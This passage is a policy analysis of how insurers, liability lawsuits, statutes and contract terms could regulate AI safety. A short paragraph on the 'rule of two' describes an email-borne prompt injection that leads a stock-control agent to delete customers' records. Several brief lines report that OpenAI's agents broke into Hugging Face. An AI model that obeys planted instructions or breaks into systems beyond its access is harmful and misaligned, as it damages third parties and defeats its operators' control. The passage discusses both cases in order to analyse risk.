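The CG 40 47 exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) calls this definition broad and warns of disputes over what the exclusions include. If an engineer asks a chatbot for help designing a ladder that later collapses and injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

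Verisk's clauses would make little difference to the wholesaler that lost $3 million in orders when an AI agent deleted its records, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. The software firm would claim on its professional or cyber policy instead. Some insurers have written their own broader exclusions. One from W.R. Berkley removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a plaintiff could leave a defendant without cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. But plaintiffs usually want an insurer to pay them, so a careful lawyer might not mention AI.

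More exclusions are on the way. On 10 July 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting clauses for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Some older cyber and professional policies cover the acts of a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover damage done by an AI agent.

More than 60 insurance groups filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, mostly with Verisk's forms, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests. After approval, an insurer still has to decide whether to add the clause when a customer's policy comes up for renewal, so these figures don't measure how many insurers actually exclude AI. AIG, for example, has the right to use its exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so.

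In July, Jergler reported that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until renewals came in. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November they were spreading through general and professional liability policies. How widely they are used overall is still unclear. Each state regulator sees only its own filings, and CSIS says no institution tracks nationally what businesses can and cannot insure.

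British insurers seem more willing than American ones to cover AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some of them were adding wording that expressly covers AI to their main business policies, while American insurers remained focused on exclusions. Lloyd's of London did something similar in 2019, when it ordered that every policy state whether it covers cyber attacks. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds that cyber, professional, product, employment and directors' liability policies are similarly unclear about AI.

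Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a deadline for ending silent AI cover, and CSIS proposes requiring insurers to state their position on AI for each type of policy. Customers would then know whether they were covered, and insurers could count their AI claims separately and learn from them. But a policy can cover AI clearly without requiring the customer to take any safety measures.

In February 2026, a Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against claims about social media addiction. CSIS treats the ruling as an example of silent cover being tested, but it is weak evidence of how courts will treat silent AI cover in general, because the claims were not about AI. It does show that a technology company can lose its insurers' defense even without an AI exclusion. A chatbot developer could face the same problem if users accused it of making them dependent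 on the chatbot.

### Why insurers are wary

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied these criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the heads of insurance companies.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Jia and colleagues' assessment of generative AI |
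|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge, because nobody validates systems systematically |
| **Maximum possible loss** | A worst case it can afford | Faulty code could cause massive disruption |
| **Average loss** | A typical loss it can afford | Potentially high |
| Frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
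| **Information** | Knowledge close to the customer's own | Hard to verify the risk or how a business manages it |
| Premiums | A price that customers can pay | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small firms |
| Limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may reduce acceptance |
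| Law | Clear legal rules | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues consider the three criteria in bold the worst problems. They also warn that the ratings are subjective. They think older kinds of AI, which do narrow tasks such as classifying data, are easier to insure.

CSIS illustrates the problem with average losses by comparing the C$812 that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. The comparison makes AI look harder to insure than it is, because an insurer would price customer-service mistakes and copyright claims separately, as it already does with car crashes and warehouse fires.

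The lack of information is a more serious obstacle. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to Jia and colleagues' report, points out that insurers can often use public data to assess a company's cybersecurity, whereas most AI systems are hidden inside the companies that use them. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and that insurers did not always know whether a customer used AI.

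Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed nevertheless thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a firm could manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature system for agents. But underwriters who don't know which customers use AI can hardly judge how well those customers manage it.

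Businesses say they want AI insurance. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than 90 per cent saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would raise their insurance spending by at least 10 per cent to get it. Respondents did not have to commit any money, however, and the researchers call the result surprisingly high and advise caution.

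More than 60 per cent of the medium and large firms in the survey believed their existing policies covered generative AI. Many may have been right, because a policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover it ("silent cover"), but that could change when they next renew.

Demand was also higher among firms that used generative AI often or had suffered a severe failure. This could lead to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. If an insurer can't tell them apart from careful customers, it has to charge everyone a high price, and the careful ones may decide the insurance isn't worth buying.

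### Policies that cover AI

Munich Re has sold insurance for the performance of AI models since 2018. It agrees a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the model does worse. For example, if a lender's software for screening mortgage applications had an agreed maximum error rate of 2 per cent and the rate rose to 5 per cent, the lender could claim for the extra mistakes. Munich Re insures a real tool of this kind, which it evaluated itself.

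This is a good example of an insurer measuring how well an AI system works before covering it. The approach suits tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. It is less suited to an agent that manages a company's email, which does many different things. Even with a low average error rate, the agent could make a rare but serious mistake, such as sending confidential files to a competitor.

Armilla covers poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. It is a managing general agent, a company that prices and sells policies on behalf of other insurers. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers regulate well because they pay for their own mistakes. That argument applies less directly to Armilla. If it misjudges a model, Chaucer and Axis Capital, its backers at Lloyd's, bear the losses first, although they could later withdraw their support.

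In January 2026, Testudo began selling AI insurance to medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. Its policies cover claims brought against the customer during the policy period. The company also compiles data on AI lawsuits, which can help it predict how often customers will face claims. The data do not show which safeguards would have prevented the harm.

Some insurers are adding AI to policies they already sell. CFC, a London company, wrote explicit AI cover into seven types of policy in June 2026. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers corrupted training data, unauthorized use of material, and breaches of the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can check a company's data and testing more easily when the company controls the model. Most small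 businesses rely on someone else's model, so this kind of cover does not help them.

To get cover from Beazley, another insurer, customers must now answer set questions about how they govern their AI. Of the examples CSIS gives from established insurers, this comes closest to a general safety rule. Its value will depend on whether Beazley checks the answers, since cyber insurers learned that a customer can truthfully report having a safeguard that doesn't work properly.

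Trout and colleagues suggest questions for underwriters to ask about an agent, such as whether it carries out actions or only recommends them, and how often people override it. They also recommend checking whether the person in charge understands precautions such as the "rule of two", which says an agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. A stock-control agent that reads suppliers' emails and can see and delete customers' records has all three, so someone could hide an instruction in an email and get the agent to delete the records. An insurer could require the software firm to remove one of the powers, or charge more if it refused.

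### AIUC-1 and the price of safety

AIUC requires more than a questionnaire. It insures only customers certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, which it revises every quarter. An AI agent has to reach set scores in quarterly tests. The policies pay up to $50 million per customer.

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards. On hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, the four differ as follows:

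| Standard | Issued by | What it asks for on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Specific safeguards, such as filters and citations, and a pass in outside tests |
| AI Risk Management Framework | The US government's standards institute, NIST | Recommended safeguards, with no certification |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | General checks on output, with no specific safeguards required |
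| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | General checks only, with no mention of hallucinations |

Three of the report's authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. They disclose this, and the other authors take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than its rivals. The comparison also lists AIUC-1's drawbacks. It is more rigid and burdensome than ISO 42001, and companies have to keep up with its changes. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to give more attention to NIST's framework when deciding what counts as reasonable care, partly because it is public and free. They also expect that a certificate will almost never settle a negligence case by itself.

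AIUC-1 has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. It could therefore lead a software firm to restrict what its agent can delete, but it could not lead OpenAI or Anthropic to train a safer model.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named AIUC policyholder in February 2026. CSIS says the company chose verification because it makes insurance available. But CSIS doesn't name any safeguard that ElevenLabs added to qualify, or give an example of another buyer changing its system to get AI cover. A company whose agent was already good enough could pass the tests without becoming safer. The certificate might still help customers choose a better product, but the strong version of the forecast holds only if insurers change what companies do.

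Lower premiums might persuade them to change. Trout and colleagues propose a simple formula for an AI premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure each time the agent acts, and exposure is how often it acts. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the customer's industry. Accumulation is an extra charge for the risk that many customers will claim at once.

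Suppose the software firm's agent changes a million records a year, and each change has a 1 in 50 million chance of causing a $3 million loss. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. If accumulation adds 50 per cent, the insurer keeps a 10 per cent margin and the other factors are 1, the premium is $60,000 × 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or $100,000. If having a human approve every deletion cuts the risk by three-quarters, the system factor falls to 0.25 and the premium to $25,000. The approval step costs $20,000 a year and saves $75,000 in premiums, so the firm has a strong reason to adopt it.

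Insurers have few past claims to use, so Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability that an agent fails by testing it in realistic conditions. This works for common mistakes, but to be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in 50 million actions, an evaluator would need about 150 million test actions without a failure. Experts can learn much faster by trying to make the agent fail, but such attacks mostly show how bad a failure could be, not how often it will happen in normal use. For rare, expensive failures, insurers will probably have to make safeguards a condition of cover instead of relying on estimated probabilities.

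Checking each system by hand also costs too much for small customers. Trout and colleagues hope that model providers will share data on how customers use their models and which controls they have turned on, as cloud companies already do for some cyber insurers. This would give insurers better information than a yearly form, but it would also make them depend on the providers, whose models may cause some of the claims.

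### The developers' own insurance

The largest AI developers have much less insurance than they might need. OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks through the broker Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement five times that size from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models.

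Trout's contacts say insurers start to take special care with policies of roughly $100 million. OpenAI's $300 million policy is well above that, so its insurers had good reason to examine the company closely. CSIS does not mention any safety condition attached to the policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Microsoft, Meta and Google have set them up for some of their risks. CSIS dismisses a captive as a "balance sheet partition", because the parent company's own money pays the claims. A captive can buy reinsurance, which would bring in an outsider with a reason to inspect the developer. It can also collect useful data, as the Harvard hospitals' captive did on anaesthesia. But those hospitals were losing money on claims every year, and a developer's captive would have no such record of catastrophes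 to learn from.

Because developers also cap what they will pay under their contracts, much of the remaining loss falls on businesses that cannot change the model.

### Whether insurers are regulating by withdrawing

CSIS's most striking evidence that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal" is a chart of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight kinds of insurance policy. Of the 112 combinations, only 13 are normally covered and another nine have limited cover. CSIS calls the chart a picture of insurers' retreat, but Jia and colleagues adapted it from work Aon published in 2023, well before Verisk's exclusions took effect. Many of the gaps also have nothing to do with AI. For example, a policy for company directors does not usually pay for damaged property, because the company buys a separate policy for that.

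The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. They say insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate market for AI cover to develop, as one did for cyber attacks. CSIS accepts that CFC, AIUC and the cyber insurer Coalition all started to offer AI cover without government help. But it argues that their coverage limits are low and that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, which is too long to wait when businesses are adopting AI so quickly.

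Abraham and Sharkey seem right that most ordinary AI mistakes are insurable. Insurers already cover bad advice, lost data and defamation by people, and an AI system can cause the same losses. CSIS has a stronger case on failures that could hit thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues fall between the two. They call the exclusions a healthy correction to policies whose premiums never accounted for AI, but they also see insurers leaving the market with no clear way back. An executive at Munich Re expects businesses that lose their cover to buy it back separately.

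CSIS's claim that many businesses treat uninsured activities as forbidden is too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept operating despite facing claims much larger than any cover they could buy. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but they gave fear of errors as the reason, not a lack of insurance. Firms that wrongly believe they have cover will not hold back either, and many have probably not read the new exclusions in their policies.

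CSIS also overlooks that exclusions could make AI safer. They remove moral hazard, so a firm rich enough to pay for its own accidents may become more careful, although it gets no advice from an insurer on how. A small firm that couldn't pay a court judgment has less to lose, and its victims would go without compensation.

Abraham and Sharkey may be right that businesses will be able to buy cover, but they do not predict that it will make AI safer. Cyber insurers became strict about safeguards only after heavy ransomware losses, and AI insurers have not yet had comparable losses. Lawsuits could cause them if courts hold AI companies and their customers liable.

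## AI lawsuits and liability law

AI insurers will not lose much money until courts make AI companies or their customers pay, and so far plaintiffs have won large sums in only a few cases. But suits are increasing fast. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits in early November 2025, eight of them against OpenAI. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

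### The leading cases

| Case | Claim | Main ruling or settlement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot's design led a 14-year-old to kill himself | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled in January 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | Pending | None yet |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Tesla's Autopilot contributed to a fatal crash | Jury verdict in August 2025, now on appeal | $243 million |
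| Mobley v. Workday | Hiring software discriminated by race, age and disability | Judge let a nationwide age-bias action proceed in May 2025 | None yet |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Anthropic copied pirated books | Settled in September 2025 | $1.5 billion |

The largest payment settled a copyright claim unrelated to safety. In June 2025 a judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors about $3,000 a book for roughly 480,000 books and to destroy the pirated files. American copyright law lets courts award at least $750 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was deliberate, without proof of lost sales. Anthropic therefore risked damages of $360 million to $72 billion, which gave it good reason to settle. No federal statute sets similar damages for a death that a chatbot helped to cause.

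The authors also gained from suing as a group. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge told other writers to bring separate suits against Anthropic, Google, Apple and three more companies. Separate suits will probably cost those writers more than a joint one.

Benavides is the only case in the table in which a jury has reached a verdict over a physical injury. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. While he bent down to find his phone, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), gives Tesla's share of the blame as 33 per cent. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive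 damages.

In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. They argue that Florida law already sets this limit and that larger awards discourage useful innovation. The same limit would defeat Weil's plan to deter catastrophes through punitive damages, since the award in his clinical trial example was 200 times the compensation.

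### Whether software is a product

The families suing OpenAI mostly claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims and will have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

American courts have long treated ideas differently from objects. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia when they picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot is software that produces text, so it resembles both the book and the software.

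In Garcia, Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that Character.AI's app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check could therefore be a defect, even though a character's gloomy opinion might not be.

Judge Conway decided only whether the case could go ahead, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling. The January 2026 settlement then ended the case before a jury or an appeals court could consider it. Settlements compensate families, but other developers learn little from a secret one about which designs the law requires. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes a journalist who called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", but that seems premature. American smokers began suing in the 1950s and mostly lost for four decades before the industry agreed to its major settlement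 in 1998.

### What counts as a defect

Even under strict liability, a plaintiff has to show that the product was defective. California courts use two tests. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This test resembles the Hand formula for negligence, except that the manufacturer has the burden of proof.

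Suppose the families argue that ChatGPT should end any conversation in which a user mentions suicide. This might save some lives, but it would also cut off people who find it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a person. A jury would have to weigh these effects against each other with little evidence about either.

Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid this problem by pointing to a safer version of the same product. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, who killed himself at 23. The suit blames ChatGPT's behaviour after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. If the earlier version behaved better, that would be evidence that OpenAI could have built a safer product.

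Other claims are harder to turn into a design rule. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 after ChatGPT drew him into conversations about Stoic philosophy, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). They say he had no history of mental illness and the chatbot convinced him life was suffering. A filter that blocked requests for suicide methods would not have stopped those early conversations. More broadly, the family objects that OpenAI lets children use a product built to keep them talking, and a jury might find that choice easier to judge than each reply.

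### Harm through a user's own act

Many AI harms happen only because a person acts on the system's output. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent decision that broke the chain of causation, except in some cases, such as when the defendant's conduct had caused the victim's mental illness.

In *Raine*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This evidence could also help his parents, because a jury may ask why the chatbot kept the conversation going if it had detected the danger that often.

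The Tesla verdict shows that a user's mistake does not always excuse the manufacturer. McGee took his eyes off the road, and the jury gave him most of the blame, but it still held Tesla responsible for a third of the harm. The jury could divide the blame because Autopilot's designers can expect some drivers to rely on it too much.

A deliberate crime is harder to foresee. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The estates of Suzanne Adams and her son, who killed her and then himself, have brought two other suits. The son's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked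 murder-suicide*.

Adams and the victims in Florida were outsiders in Trout's sense, the people for whom liability should matter most. But outsiders often have the most difficulty proving causation. Victims of a terrorist who used a model to make a biological weapon would face the same problem on a far larger scale.

### Protection for speech

American websites are largely immune from lawsuits over what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a site as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the immunity probably does not cover most of them. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said it was never meant to protect them.

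Character.AI argued instead that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave its users a right to receive the characters' messages. Conway said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. If a higher court disagrees, plaintiffs will have to concentrate on features such as age checks and parental controls, and developers will have less reason to fear lawsuits over their models' output.

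Speech claims can also fail for simpler reasons. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the statement did not believe it and had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors. Disclaimers may protect a developer against claims like this one, but they do not protect a stranger whom a user harms.

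### Who pays along the chain

Plaintiffs often sue every company that helped create a product, partly because the one closest to them may be unable to pay. Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had supplied technology and rehired the founders. According to a summary of the ruling by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, the judge found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the danger. The judge also kept the founders in the case because of their personal involvement.

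Shavell objects that making a related company pay improves safety only if that company can control the risk. Google could have refused to supply a start-up that ignored safety, so the threat of liability might make such suppliers more careful. It might also make them avoid small companies altogether.

In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley says that employers' use of Workday's software led them to reject him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that it only sold software and that the employers made the decisions. In 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed it part of the task of choosing applicants. Discrimination law could therefore make some developers liable for what their customers do with AI, even if a court decides that software is not a product.

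A contract between a developer and its customer does not bind anyone else. The software firm in the earlier example had agreed to a $40,000 cap, but a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot running on the same model could sue the developer for the full loss. Stricter liability to outsiders could therefore put pressure on developers that their customers' insurers cannot.

### Whether lawsuits have changed products

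Companies have often made their products safer after someone sued, but other pressures were growing at the same time.

| Product | Lawsuit and publicity | Product change | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia sued in October 2024, with wide news coverage | Suicide-prevention notices in October 2024, a separate model for teenagers that December, and no open-ended chats for under-18s from November 2025 | Federal inquiry into chatbots in September 2025; California law on companion chatbots signed that October |
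| ChatGPT | The Raines sued on 26 August 2025, with wide coverage that day | Parental controls on 29 September 2025 | The same inquiry and law |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Benavides's family sued in 2021; verdict in August 2025 | Stronger driver warnings from December 2023; Autopilot name gone from California marketing by February 2026 | Federal investigation from August 2021; recall in December 2023; California ruling on misleading marketing in December 2025 |

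Character.AI announced its first safeguards as news of Garcia's suit broke. It must have started work on them earlier, perhaps because it knew a suit was coming. A year later it made its largest change, ending open-ended chats for children. By then it faced several more suits and the federal inquiry, and two senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

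The Raine suit more likely had a direct effect, because OpenAI promised parental controls within days and released them within five weeks. But OpenAI had already been trying to make its models less flattering since April. Meta also changed how its chatbots talked to teenagers that August, after Reuters published Meta's internal guidelines and a senator opened an inquiry. OpenAI might therefore have acted without the lawsuit, though probably more slowly.

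No court had ordered anyone to pay in either case. The suits may have worked mainly by drawing attention to the deaths, which led journalists and politicians to demand changes. Garcia campaigned for the California law. Companies may respond to such pressure even if they do not expect to pay much in damages. But the economic theory of liability does not describe this kind of pressure, and insurers have no obvious part in it.

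The changes also do not prove that children are safer. Mathias Habib died almost seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT, and parents who are not worried have little reason to turn on the controls.

Tesla issued the recall after the federal investigation, and changed the name after California's vehicle regulator threatened to suspend its sales. The jury's $243 million verdict came between the two and may have added to the pressure, but regulators had demanded both changes directly.

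A court can also order a company to make a change, which makes it much clearer that the lawsuit caused it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI says it first heard about the situation the day before she sued and suspended his account that day. Her lawyer says it had refused to act for months. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge then ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs. The suit may not have caused the suspension, but the order stopped OpenAI from reversing it.

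California law may sometimes discourage safety improvements. In strict product liability cases, though generally not in negligence cases, a jury there can treat a later safety change as evidence that the original design was defective. A company that faces both kinds of claim might therefore delay a change until its lawyers have approved it.

### Suits to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to bar the companies from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the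 whole community.

The nonprofits use the companies' own statements against them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If Anthropic is right, neither damages nor insurance can deal with the worst risks, which supports the nonprofits' request for a ban.

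Private plaintiffs who ask a court to halt work on frontier AI models under California's unfair competition law face serious obstacles. They can sue only if they have lost money or property, although the state's supreme court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice. The judge would also have to decide what counts as a frontier model and which safeguards would allow work to resume. A regulator would have to make the same choices, but would have technical staff and a mandate from the legislature. A successful suit would amount to direct regulation by a judge, and insurers would have little influence over the result.

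State governments have asked for similar orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, though Florida's attorney general has also asked another court to cut Tesla's damages for the sake of innovation. Eight more states sued in October, mainly accusing OpenAI of making false claims about safety, and Iowa has a separate complaint about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also want to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that these models share human values.

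After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. No other AI lawsuit has been followed by such a large change in a developer's behavior. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and reports of further attacks appeared in late September. Those incidents gave OpenAI, its investors and the federal government reasons to want a pause regardless of the lawsuit. The judge has not ruled on Florida's request, so OpenAI could presumably resume training whenever it decided its safeguards were good enough.

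### Laws that create or limit claims

Legislatures can settle many of these questions directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, including AI and software that people use online. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A directive binds governments, so if a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot use the new rules against a private company until the country adopts them.

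The directive also helps victims prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can make the same presumption if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Companies can try to rebut these presumptions, but they cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

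Public safety rules make European lawsuits easier to win because victims can cite breaches of them. Victims will have fewer breaches to cite until the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but only individuals can claim, so the wholesaler that lost $3 million in orders would get nothing. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court reasoned similarly about a newspaper whose health column gave a reader harmful advice. European judges may therefore have to separate a chatbot's design from its words, as Conway did.

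A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, including use by deployers. It might have helped job applicants like Mobley, whose losses the product directive does not cover. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over careless use of AI still depend on each country's law.

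U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Deployers would be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported in November that Congress had still not regulated AI, though the Democrats who won control of it in the midterm elections want to. If the Act has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

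States have moved in both directions:

- California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the system acted autonomously.
- California's SB 243, the law on companion chatbots, lets people sue if a violation injures them. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 for each violation, whichever is greater.
- Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans certain harmful uses of AI, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.
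- A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could bring it back.

California has been more cautious about imposing liability for catastrophes. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some of them. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, instead requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of this change because of their doubts about insurers. They also point out that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. For $1 billion of damage, the maximum penalty is 0.1 per cent of the harm. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, so the threat to a developer depends mostly on how courts define a product and decide who caused the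 harm.

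## Safety terms in contracts

Companies can set safety rules for each other without a court or a legislature. Before signing a contract, a buyer may demand a certificate from an outside tester, a right to audit the seller's systems, or proof of insurance. It may also ask for an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone sues the buyer over the seller's product. The seller can legally refuse, but it loses the sale. If it agrees and then breaks its promise, it can lose the contract and owe damages.

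According to CSIS, businesses routinely turn away suppliers that can't prove they are insured. The best-documented example of a private safety rule spreading through contracts comes from card payments.

### How card networks set a security standard

In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks merged their security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has 12 main requirements for any business that handles card numbers, such as encrypting the numbers when sending them over public networks. No US federal law requires shops to follow it.

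Visa has contracts with the banks that process shops' payments, but not with most of the shops themselves. Those banks require each shop to follow the standard. When a shop breaks the rules, Visa charges the bank, which takes the money from the shop. A shop that will not comply can lose the ability to accept cards. The largest merchants need an outside assessment every year, while small ones mostly fill in a questionnaire.

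Merchants took the card industry's data security standard more seriously once money was at stake. In March 2006 only 12 per cent of the largest American merchants had shown Visa that they complied. That December Visa offered banks $20 million in rewards and threatened fines of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that did not comply. By the end of 2007, 77 per cent had shown that they did.

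Many companies passed their yearly assessment and then let their security slip. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, found that only 27.9 per cent of the organisations it checked in 2019 met every requirement between assessments, down from 55.4 per cent in 2016.

Verizon has also said that none of the breached companies it investigated was fully compliant at the time. If compliance made no difference, at least a quarter of them should have been compliant, so the standard probably helps. But investigators look harder for faults after a theft than assessors do before one, and a single lapse is enough to fail. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and by mid-December thieves had taken 40 million card numbers. Heartland, a payment processor, had also passed before thieves stole about 130 million card numbers. Visa removed Heartland from its list of approved companies in March 2009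 and put it back within two months.

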